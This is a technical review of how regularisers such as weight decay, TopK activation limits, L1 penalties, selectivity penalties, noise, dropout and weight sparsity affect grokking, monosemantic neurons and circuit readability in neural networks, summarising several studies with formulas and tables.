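where a measures how strongly the error changes the features. A pattern that is not part of the target leaves no error to learn from, so decay shrinks its strength to zero. If a pattern has size y in the target, its strength settles at −λ + √(λ² + ay). With a and y both equal to 1 and λ = 0.01, a pattern that starts with a strength of 0.01 ends at 0.99. Its unlearned fraction falls from 67% to 2%.

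This calculation tracks one pattern and ignores most of its interactions with the others. It also assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. Pracher and colleagues point out that homogeneity does not guarantee that a is positive, so the equation does not prove that useful features must grow.

They therefore looked for this growth in a network trained on addition modulo 97. The kernel's wave-like structure became clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time.

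In another experiment, they trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. During the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, an extra penalty pushed one network in each pair to match the kernel of a network trained earlier. The networks with the extra penalty reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This suggests that the kernel's structure helps cause generalisation. Because the extra penalty changed several Fourier components at once, the experiment does not test the equation for a single pattern.

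### Too little decay and too much

If feature growth depends on decay, weaker decay should lengthen the delay before a network generalises. Pracher and colleagues predict that this delay, measured in updates, is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate η and the decay λ, so halving either one doubles the delay.

They tested this on addition modulo 23 by training 7,560 networks over a grid of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. Each network had 256 hidden neurons and trained for 24,000 updates on 368 pairs, leaving 161 for testing. The table shows four networks from the grid.

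| Outcome | Learning rate | Decay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.87 | 0.000033 | Fitted the training pairs but failed on unseen ones |
| Grokking | 2.36 | 0.00012 | Reached 90% on unseen pairs after 8,300 updates |
| Forgetting | 1.43 | 0.00125 | Training accuracy peaked at 95%, then fell to 20% |
| No fitting | 28.7 | 0.00019 | Never reached 90% on the training pairs |

The product of learning rate and weight decay is almost ten times smaller for the memorising network than for the one that grokked. By the inverse rule, the memorising network would have needed about 81,000 updates to reach 90%, far more than it received.

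Among the networks that eventually grokked, the time to reach 10% accuracy on unseen pairs followed the predicted rule. The boundary between memorisation and grokking also had roughly the expected shape at weak decay. On a plot with logarithmic axes, its slope was −1.17, compared with −1 for an exact inverse relationship. Pracher and colleagues fitted their theoretical curve to this boundary, so the match supports the curve's general form but not the predicted amount of feature growth.

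Excessive decay can harm a network, as it did the forgetting network. Increasing decay first keeps useful patterns too weak for the network to generalise, then prevents the network from fitting even the training pairs. Very high learning rates caused a separate failure by making training unstable.

Pracher and colleagues also trained 1,890 small transformers, which showed similar regions of memorisation, grokking and failure, and the same inverse relationship, even though transformers are not homogeneous. Both grids used only one set of starting weights and one split of the data, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance. Neither grid included runs without weight decay, so they show how the strength of decay affects grokking but not whether decay is necessary.

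### Grokking without new features

Late generalisation can occur without feature learning. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can occur in ridge regression, a linear model trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. The model's features are fixed in advance, and training changes only their weights.

The proof assumes many more features than training examples. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, the data can determine the weights in at most 100 directions. In the other 900, the data loss has no slope, so training on it leaves the random starting weights unchanged. These weights don't affect predictions on the training examples, but they distort predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, it takes about 23,000 steps to reduce their contribution to the squared error to 1% of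 its starting value. With λ ten times smaller, it takes about 230,000.

The model therefore memorises quickly and generalises late. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in networks whose hidden layers they froze at random weights. Weight decay made these networks generalise without producing any new features. If the trained weights start at zero instead, they contain no unwanted random values, and the model reaches essentially the same final solution without decay.

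The delay in ridge regression follows the same inverse rule as the delay in Pracher and colleagues' networks. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this timing whether a network is learning features or slowly removing random weights. Their kernel measurements are better evidence of feature learning because they show features changing.

Success on unseen pairs in modular addition is some evidence of feature learning. Pracher and colleagues cite work by Mohamadi and others showing that networks with nearly fixed features can need many more examples to learn this task than networks that change their features.

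### Grokking without weight decay

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. In exact arithmetic, this loss never reaches zero, so a perfect fit can't explain why classifiers often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to rounding errors.

Cross-entropy normally uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each answer's score and divides by the total to get probabilities. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing its predictions. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives 1. When the correct answer's score is about 16 higher than the others, their contributions are therefore lost from the total, and the computed loss and the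 gradient for the correct answer both become zero.

Weight decay helps by keeping the weights, and therefore the scores, small. To test whether decay was necessary, Prieto and colleagues replaced eˣ with StableMax, a function that equals x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With StableMax, a score of 16 contributes 17 to the total instead of about 8.9 million.

With StableMax, networks with two hidden layers trained on 40% of the pairs grokked addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With ordinary softmax and no decay, their accuracy on unseen pairs had stayed at chance. The total size of the weights grew substantially during training with StableMax, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. Because StableMax changes the data loss and adds no penalty on the weights, this is strong evidence that grokking does not require weight decay.

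Prieto and colleagues also developed ⊥Grad, a method that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. In one test, it reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This is weaker evidence that regularisation is unnecessary, because ⊥Grad itself constrains training by restricting the direction of the updates.

Changing the data can also reduce the need for decay, which seems to matter most when the data are easy to memorise. With more training pairs, networks using ordinary softmax began to generalise without decay, until rounding errors stopped them. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual number codes with random binary codes of length 14, accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together.

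Further counterexamples come from networks trained with squared error. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, link grokking to the point when a network stops relying on its initial features and learns new ones. Prieto and colleagues report that this happened without regularisation in their shallow networks, but that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. Tian suggests that plain gradient descent may take longer than Adam to fit the output layer, which gives the hidden layer more time to learn from the early signal.

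### Fourier features without weight decay

These results do not settle whether meaningful features require weight decay. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and the size of the weights, not whether the hidden neurons learned Fourier features. Gromov's result is closer to a direct counterexample because, according to Xu and colleagues, Gromov attributed grokking in two-layer networks trained without regularisation to feature learning.

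Models other than neural networks can also learn features of this kind. Mallinar and colleagues found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines. These models repeatedly fit a predictor, measure which input directions most affect its output, and give those directions more weight in the next fit. Pracher and colleagues report that block-circulant features appeared after the training error had vanished. In a circulant matrix, each row is a copy of the previous one shifted by one place, and Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every such matrix. The features therefore have a Fourier structure, even though the models have no hidden neurons for weight decay to act on. Nanda's transformers picked out a few individual frequencies, but this structure does not show that recursive feature machines did the same.

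Pracher and colleagues cite experiments in which regularisers that encourage sparsity or low rank also produced similar delayed transitions. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as able to trigger or speed up the move from fixed features to feature learning. This description fits the evidence better than treating decay as a requirement. The causal role of weight size remains unclear, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

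The strongest version of the claim is therefore false for grokking and probably for Fourier features too. The weaker version is well supported, because Tian's networks failed without weight decay and succeeded when it was added. But the benefit of decay depends on the loss, the starting weights, the learning rate and the amount of data.

### How far the theories reach

Tian's energy function applies to any input, but the proof that its peaks are meaningful holds only for group arithmetic. A group is a set with an operation that can be undone, such as addition modulo M or rearranging a row of objects. Features for groups other than modular addition can be more complicated than waves, and *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Later work disputed that paper's account of how networks compute with other groups.

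Other arithmetic tasks can be harder to interpret. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known formula to look for in the network. Even on modular addition, the solution depends on the network and how it is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which simple networks without attention used about M/2 frequencies, transformers used far fewer, and other changes to the training settings produced different circuits.

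Pracher and colleagues' residual formula applies beyond modular addition, but only to homogeneous networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty in the loss. Biases, normalisation and standard attention break homogeneity. The formula also assumes that every update uses the whole training set, and it does not cover AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient. The transformer experiments suggest that the overall pattern holds outside these conditions, but they do not test the detailed theory.

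Photographs and text may have no natural equivalent of the Fourier waves. Decay could still leave error in weakly represented patterns and cause the network to strengthen them. But the formula identifies these patterns by how easily the network can learn them, so they need not match concepts that people recognise.

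## Sparse activity, selectivity penalties and noise during training

Weight decay limits the size of the weights but lets any number of neurons be active at once. Other regularisers act on the activations, and some directly target how selective each neuron is. One of the simplest keeps only a few neurons active on each input.

### Why a limit on activity should make neurons specialise

Suppose a hidden neuron is active for both dogs and aeroplanes. Whenever it is active, it adds the same pattern to the layer's output, scaled by its activation. If dogs and aeroplanes need different outputs, this pattern is partly wrong for at least one of them. In an ordinary layer, hundreds of other active neurons can cancel the error. If a TopK rule allows only eight active neurons, only seven others can help cancel it, so giving dogs and aeroplanes separate neurons lowers the loss.

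The layer also has to be wide. If K of its N neurons are active on each input, the average neuron is active on a fraction K/N of inputs. With K = 8, this is 3.1% in a layer of 256 neurons and 0.1% in a layer of 8,192, so the average neuron in the narrow layer has to cover 32 times as many inputs. The wide layer still has many possible codes, because there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight of its 8,192 neurons.

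This argument predicts specialised neurons, but people might not recognise what the neurons specialise in.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues tested the idea in the Sparse Transformer, the story-trained model whose neurons for loud noises and morals appeared in the first section. It has five layers and represents each token by a vector x of 256 numbers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block with one hidden layer of neurons, which computes

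output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where V_in and V_out are the incoming and outgoing weights. The output is a sum of at most K vectors, one for each active neuron.

They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and five settings for K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Every model used the same random seed and trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. A neuron that never ranks among the top K gets no gradient from the data and can't recover by itself, so every 1,000 steps they reset neurons that were active on fewer than five in a million tokens.

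Across the grid, the loss on new stories roughly followed the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width in multiples of 256. Both exponents are small and negative, so widening the layer or allowing more active neurons lowers the loss slightly. When K falls from 64 to 8, the layer has to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

The main sparse model, with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, had to be eight times as wide as a dense model (one with no limit on activity) to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. With K = 8, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the share of dead neurons from about 3.5% to 22.9%.

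The table compares the main sparse model with three dense ones.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making a dense layer 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.10, and adding the TopK rule at that width raised it by another 0.20. The sparse model scored 0.366 above chance, more than three times the margin of 0.105 for the dense model with equal loss. These results strongly support the modest version of the claim, that a regulariser produces more readable neurons when little else changes.

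The intervals account for the choice of 100 neurons but not for variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues scored only one sparse model, so the results don't show whether K = 64 would have been enough. The model is also small, and its neurons mostly track surface patterns, characters' states and the conventions of simple stories. It is unknown whether TopK would work as well for more abstract features.

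### Small circuits

Readable neurons are more useful if people can follow how they combine. A circuit is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues found that 95% of this probability remains when they zero all but 11 of the MLP neurons. Zeroing only those 11 leaves 20% of it, while zeroing 11 random neurons leaves almost all.

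Some of the 11 neurons respond to single words, one responds to hunger, and others raise the probability of verbs. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. But a circuit that reproduces a prediction may not be the only one. For one prompt, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of its probability, so other neurons must support the same word. Korznikov and colleagues give no comparable counts for their dense models, so these results don't show that sparsity made the circuits smaller.

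### Compressing sparse features into a dense layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to test what happens to readable features when a layer has too few neurons for them. They took the 8,192-neuron MLP from the model's middle layer (the teacher) and trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to copy its outputs, a procedure called distillation. The student copied the teacher fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

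When the student's activations were averaged over the inputs that activated a given teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, 80% of each student neuron's activity came from about 150 teacher neurons. The second number mostly follows from the first, because if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons is spread over 20 student neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons must receive about 160 on average. The first number is more informative, since it shows that each sparse feature was concentrated in about 2% of the student's neurons.

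One student neuron mixed four unrelated teacher neurons, which responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promoted body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to share student neurons. The student's weights also reflected the mixing. The average of a student neuron's teachers' weight vectors, weighted by their contributions, had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weight vector, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled.

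The student can therefore compute nearly the same function as a layer of readable neurons even though its own neurons are unreadable. This fits the weakest version of the claim, in which a regulariser puts existing features into a readable form. But the features came from a teacher trained with TopK, so the experiment doesn't show that a dense network trained directly on the stories would learn them. The student was also narrower than the teacher and had no limit on activity, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

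### Softer pressure towards sparsity

An earlier attempt to make language-model neurons readable used an activation function instead of a fixed limit. Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share in a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

SoLU changes neuron values of 3, 1 and 1 to about 2.36, 0.11 and 0.11. The largest value goes from three times the others to 22 times. SoLU thus favours codes in which a few neurons dominate.

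SoLU shrinks small activations but doesn't set them to zero, so later weights can amplify them again. A neuron may look monosemantic because its responses to other features have become too small to notice, even though the network still uses them. Korznikov and colleagues note that SoLU's designers warned of this. A TopK rule sets the small values to zero, which leaves later weights nothing to amplify.

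Another approach penalises the network through sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the network's own neurons don't have to be sparse. In one small experiment, researchers trained a four-layer, character-level language model on Shakespeare together with an SAE at each of five points in the network. They added the SAEs' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties to the model's own loss, which encouraged the model to learn activations that a few SAE units could reconstruct. The model could also have reduced the error by shrinking all its activations, so they divided the error by the activations' size.

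To check that the model itself had changed, the researchers discarded these SAEs and fitted new ones. With about 50 active units, replacing the penalised model's activations with the new reconstructions harmed its predictions less than in a model trained without the penalty. This advantage was less consistent in one layer. The penalised model also predicted text slightly better, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting on a small dataset.

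These measurements cover sparsity and reconstruction, not what the features mean. A model could improve on both by packing several concepts into each SAE unit. The researchers saw no sign of this in the features they examined, but they did not measure it.

### How one neuron can win two features

Pressure towards sparse activity can still leave neurons that mix unrelated features, even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity because it results from chance in the starting weights. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same project, works through the simplest case.

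The network reconstructs n features from m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each training input contains exactly one feature. The vector Wᵢ holds the weights from feature i to the hidden neurons, and the network uses the same weights in reverse to produce its output. The output passes through a ReLU, but the hidden layer does not, so hidden activations can be negative. The loss is

Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

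The first term is the error in reconstructing the feature that is present. The second is interference, the error from nonzero outputs for the other features. The third is an L1 penalty on activity, where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations when feature i is present.

If we ignore interference and a constant factor, a weight of size a changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) a − λ

The reconstruction term pushes large weights up faster than small ones, while L1 pulls all of them down equally. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01 and one of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), or 0.1 here. As ‖Wᵢ‖² approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until a single neuron represents the feature. That neuron is most likely to be the one that started with the largest weight.

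Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, the expected number of colliding pairs is 32,640/4,096, or about 8.

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If dogs and aeroplanes both push the neuron up, an image of a dog also produces some output for "aeroplane". This error pushes both weights down until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If dogs push the neuron to +1 and aeroplanes push it to −1, an image of a dog produces −1 for "aeroplane", which the output ReLU turns into zero. No error then separates the two features, so the neuron continues to represent both.

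The signs differ in about half of collisions, so four of the eight should produce a polysemantic neuron. The project's formula for the final number of such neurons, n²/4m, also gives 65,536/16,384 = 4. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts followed this formula, including the factor of 1/4.

Widening the layer reduces the problem slowly. With 256 neurons, one per feature, the formula predicts 64 mixed neurons, a quarter of the layer. Reducing the expected number to one takes 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. Superposition, by contrast, is no longer necessary once there are as many neurons as features.

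### What incidental polysemanticity says about L1

The L1 penalty reduces mixing overall. Without it, rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, and nearly every neuron would respond to every feature. The penalty gives most features a neuron of their own, though a few still share one by chance. In the example with 4,096 neurons, only about eight of the 256 features share a neuron.

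These mixed neurons are also unusually easy to interpret, because one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. Someone who looked at the positive and negative activations separately would see two monosemantic units. A neuron could not represent features this way with a ReLU on the hidden layer. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that other collisions might also be harmless, such as those between features that occur in different contexts, if the network can use the context to tell them apart.

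A reader of the project's report raised a stronger objection, that the result may depend on never showing the network two features together. If an image contains both a dog and an aeroplane, their contributions of +1 and −1 cancel and the network detects neither. Training to reduce this error would push the features into separate neurons. The reader therefore predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but argued that most unrelated features seldom occur together in practice.

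Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that they established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It adds that one cannot tell from a neuron's mixed responses alone whether a lack of space or an accident of training caused them.

The remedy for a neuron that mixes two features depends on the cause. If the mixing is accidental, it may be possible to separate the features without changing the architecture. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but does not test, duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy takes one feature.

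### Penalising and rewarding class selectivity

Designers can also put a measure of selectivity directly into the loss. Leavitt and Morcos did this with the class selectivity index from the first section, which compares a unit's response to its favourite class with its average response to the others. They minimised

classification loss − α × mean selectivity

so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, because later layers have more units and would otherwise dominate. For each setting they trained 20 networks.

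ResNet-18 trained without the extra term classified 51.6% of new images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and had a mean selectivity of 0.35. A unit with this score responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was no different from that of the ordinary network. Accuracy fell below that level only under stronger penalties.

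On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve a smaller ResNet's accuracy, but it could reduce selectivity from 0.22 to almost zero while lowering accuracy by only about two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy far more. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell at even the smallest reward tested, and it was only about 25% with α = 5.

A network might satisfy the selectivity penalty by rotating selective directions away from single neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos compared penalised and ordinary networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, and found that their representations still differed. They also searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed selectivity and not just moved it away from single neurons. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed,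 so class information there may have moved from single neurons to combinations of them.

These results count against using class selectivity as a goal, but they are weaker evidence about meaningful features in general, since interpretable detectors for edges or textures, which many classes share, can have low class selectivity. Rewarding every layer for detecting single classes may have damaged the networks by removing such shared features. The reward did not work through sparsity, since most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen.

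Other ways of making image features more readable have reduced accuracy much less. Qi Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary contrastive learning with the non-negative version described earlier and with a sparse autoencoder, both of which give more monosemantic features. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100.

| Features | Clean data | Noisy labels | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 66.8% | 34.4% | 28.7% |
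| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% | 30.6% |
| Non-negative contrastive | 66.7% | 48.1% | 33.3% |

The three performed almost equally well on clean data, but the more monosemantic features did much better when 90% of the training labels were noisy. Readable features therefore don't generally require the loss of accuracy seen in Leavitt and Morcos's networks.

### Should training encourage monosemantic neurons?

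Some researchers propose inhibiting monosemantic neurons when training language models, arguing that larger and more capable models have fewer of them. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) disputes this and reports no clear relation between model size and monosemanticity.

It also reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that people prefer, made models more monosemantic. Adding a regulariser that decorrelates features to DPO made activations more diverse and widened the gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The resulting models also followed preferences better on three datasets. The paper concludes that training should encourage monosemanticity.

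The regulariser reduces correlations between features, and the paper treats low correlation as a proxy for monosemanticity. This proxy is weak because neurons can be uncorrelated and still mix several features, as with the covariance penalties used in self-supervised learning. The experiment is therefore evidence that decorrelation helps preference training, but much weaker evidence that monosemantic neurons help. The paper also describes much of its analysis as ad hoc.

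The disagreement also conflates whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons with whether those neurons are harmful. The first could be true without the second, because superposition may help larger models represent more features. Testing for harm would require changing monosemanticity while holding the number of features fixed, which nobody knows how to do in a large language model.

### How noise acts as a penalty

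Noise can regularise a network without an explicit penalty in its loss. Suppose a layer's output is a weighted sum of hidden activations hᵢ, and training adds random noise to each activation. If the noise averages zero and is independent between neurons, each neuron adds its noise variance times ‖wᵢ‖², the squared length of its outgoing weights, to the expected squared error. This added error acts as a penalty whose form depends on the kind of noise.

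| Noise on each activation | Average added error | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed variance σ² | σ² Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² | L2 penalty on outgoing weights |
| Variance equal to hᵢ | Σᵢ hᵢ‖wᵢ‖² | L1 penalty on activity |
| Dropout of half the neurons | Σᵢ hᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² | L2 penalty on activity |

*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) derived the second penalty and pointed out that it pushes many activations to zero if activations can't be negative. Dropout, in the last row, randomly sets neurons to zero. With a dropout rate of one half, doubling the surviving activations keeps each activation's mean at hᵢ and gives it a variance of hᵢ². These formulas are exact for a linear output with squared error, but only a guide for deep networks.

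### Latent noise in a bilinear network

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, tested fixed-size noise in networks whose features can be calculated from the weights alone. They replaced the usual activation function with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of the input:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output of the network is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and one can rewrite it as

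output = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

where the vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and λᵢ says how strongly each one raises or lowers the output. The product x₁x₂, for example, equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so its two directions are the sum and the difference of the inputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, each vᵢ can be displayed as an image. Keeping only the ten most important directions for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one point.

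They trained single-layer networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise, which they called "latent noise", to the input of every layer. The noise's standard deviation was a third of the input's.

| Training | Accuracy | Appearance of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.05% | Noisy, with large values near the edge of the image |
| Latent noise | 98.34% | Less noisy, with the edge values gone |
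| Weight decay | Lower | Less fine-grained noise |
| Both | Same as without regularisation | Cleanest |

Digits rarely reach the edge of the image, so the training data barely constrain the weights on edge pixels. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the large weights there come from overfitting to a few unusual images. Noise penalises such weights because it affects those pixels in every image. They also suggest that noise between layers forces each feature to be strong enough to stand out from random activity.

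The networks in the first and last rows were equally accurate, but one had much more readable weights. This supports the point that many solutions fit the data, and that a regulariser can select a more readable one. However, Pearce and colleagues judged the images by eye, on a simple task where a good feature looks like part of a digit.

Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction does not favour any axes, so the method finds its own directions, which are not neurons. These directions are not always monosemantic. Because vᵢ·x is squared, an input can activate a direction by matching either its positive or its negative part. For example, one direction for the digit 1 responded to strokes slanting in two different ways.

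### Dropout, redundancy and mixed neurons

Dropout favours redundancy. If one neuron contributes 1 to an output, dropping half of all neurons at random and doubling the outputs of the rest adds an average squared error of 1. If two neurons contribute 0.5 each, the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and with ten neurons contributing equally it is only 0.1. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothesis that dropout therefore encourages polysemantic neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) cites Marshall and Kirchner, who link robustness to redundant codes that discourage monosemantic neurons.

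But a feature can be spread over several neurons without those neurons mixing features. In a linear layer with two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1, four neurons can hold two dedicated copies of each feature. Dropout then adds an error of 1, and no mixed code does better. With three neurons, giving one feature two copies and the other one copy adds 1.5, whereas three mixed neurons with directions 120° apart add 1.33. Dropout favours mixing in the three-neuron case because there are too few neurons to give both features two copies.

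Non-negative activity can reverse this preference. The dropout penalty in the table has the same form as the energy penalty of Whittington and colleagues, so dropout also favours one factor per neuron in the earlier example of two factors that are always present. So we can't tell from theory alone whether dropout makes neurons more or less readable.

Experiments on image networks suggest that dropout changes which concepts the neurons detect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions that activate each unit with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures and other concepts. A network trained without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than one trained with it. This does not fit the idea that dropout simply destroys readable units.

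Batch normalisation had a clearer negative effect. It standardises each unit's activations using the average and spread of the current batch, which adds some noise because batches differ. Bau and colleagues found fewer concept detectors in a network trained with it. They suggested that standardising the units makes it easier for training to rotate the hidden layer, so that features no longer line up with individual neurons. If so, the concepts may still have been present as directions that a test of single units would miss.

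## Sparse weights and penalties on neighbouring units

A TopK rule can make single neurons readable, but it doesn't limit how many connections each neuron has. In the Sparse Transformer, only eight of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on each input, but every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 numbers in the token's vector. Following a computation also requires knowing which neurons affect which others. Some regularisers act directly on these connections.

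### Three kinds of sparsity

Besides sparse activity (few active neurons on any one input) and sparse weights (few connections), a network can have sparse circuits, in which each feature directly affects only a few others.

The Sparse Transformer has sparse activity without sparse weights. Conversely, a network with few connections could have every neuron active on every input. Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits only if each feature corresponds to a single neuron, because the feature then has no more connections than that neuron, whereas a feature spread over forty neurons has the connections of all forty.

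### Interference weights

A network can be hard to read even when all its features are clear. The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Multiplying a feature's outgoing vector by the incoming vector of a feature in a later layer gives a virtual weight, which measures how strongly the first feature affects the second. The network doesn't store virtual weights anywhere. In the Sparse Transformer, only 4.2 million trained weights determine the roughly 67 million virtual weights between two layers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and forming useful connections also creates unneeded ones.

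*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these unwanted connections, which it calls interference weights. The five features spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane show how they arise. A circuit that only has to copy each feature to the next layer needs five connections of strength 1. But every feature also has a virtual weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features further away. Someone who had identified all five features perfectly would still see 20 connections that serve no purpose.

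In this example, every interference weight is smaller than the useful ones. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. They also compared two toy networks trained from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They describe all these results as very preliminary.

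In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, then calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For example, the model processes "ACETYLCHOLINE" as several tokens, and the correct continuation after "IN" is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other contributions usually cancel this one, so it does little damage, but anyone who interpreted the circuit from its largest weights would misunderstand it.

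Turner and colleagues then removed the virtual weights with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights in a model with a single layer. In a random sample of virtual weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average, most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that deleting interference after training won't produce a sparse, readable network unless someone finds a better set of features.

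An ordinary penalty on the trained weights can't target interference, because each virtual weight is a sum of products of trained weights, and each trained weight contributes to thousands of virtual weights. The alternative is to train a network with so few connections that little interference can arise.

### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with sparse weights on Python code. After every AdamW step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, effectively applying a TopK rule to the weights. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough.

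Training starts with no weights removed. In most runs, the fraction of weights that are nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also tried the smooth approximation to L0 from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

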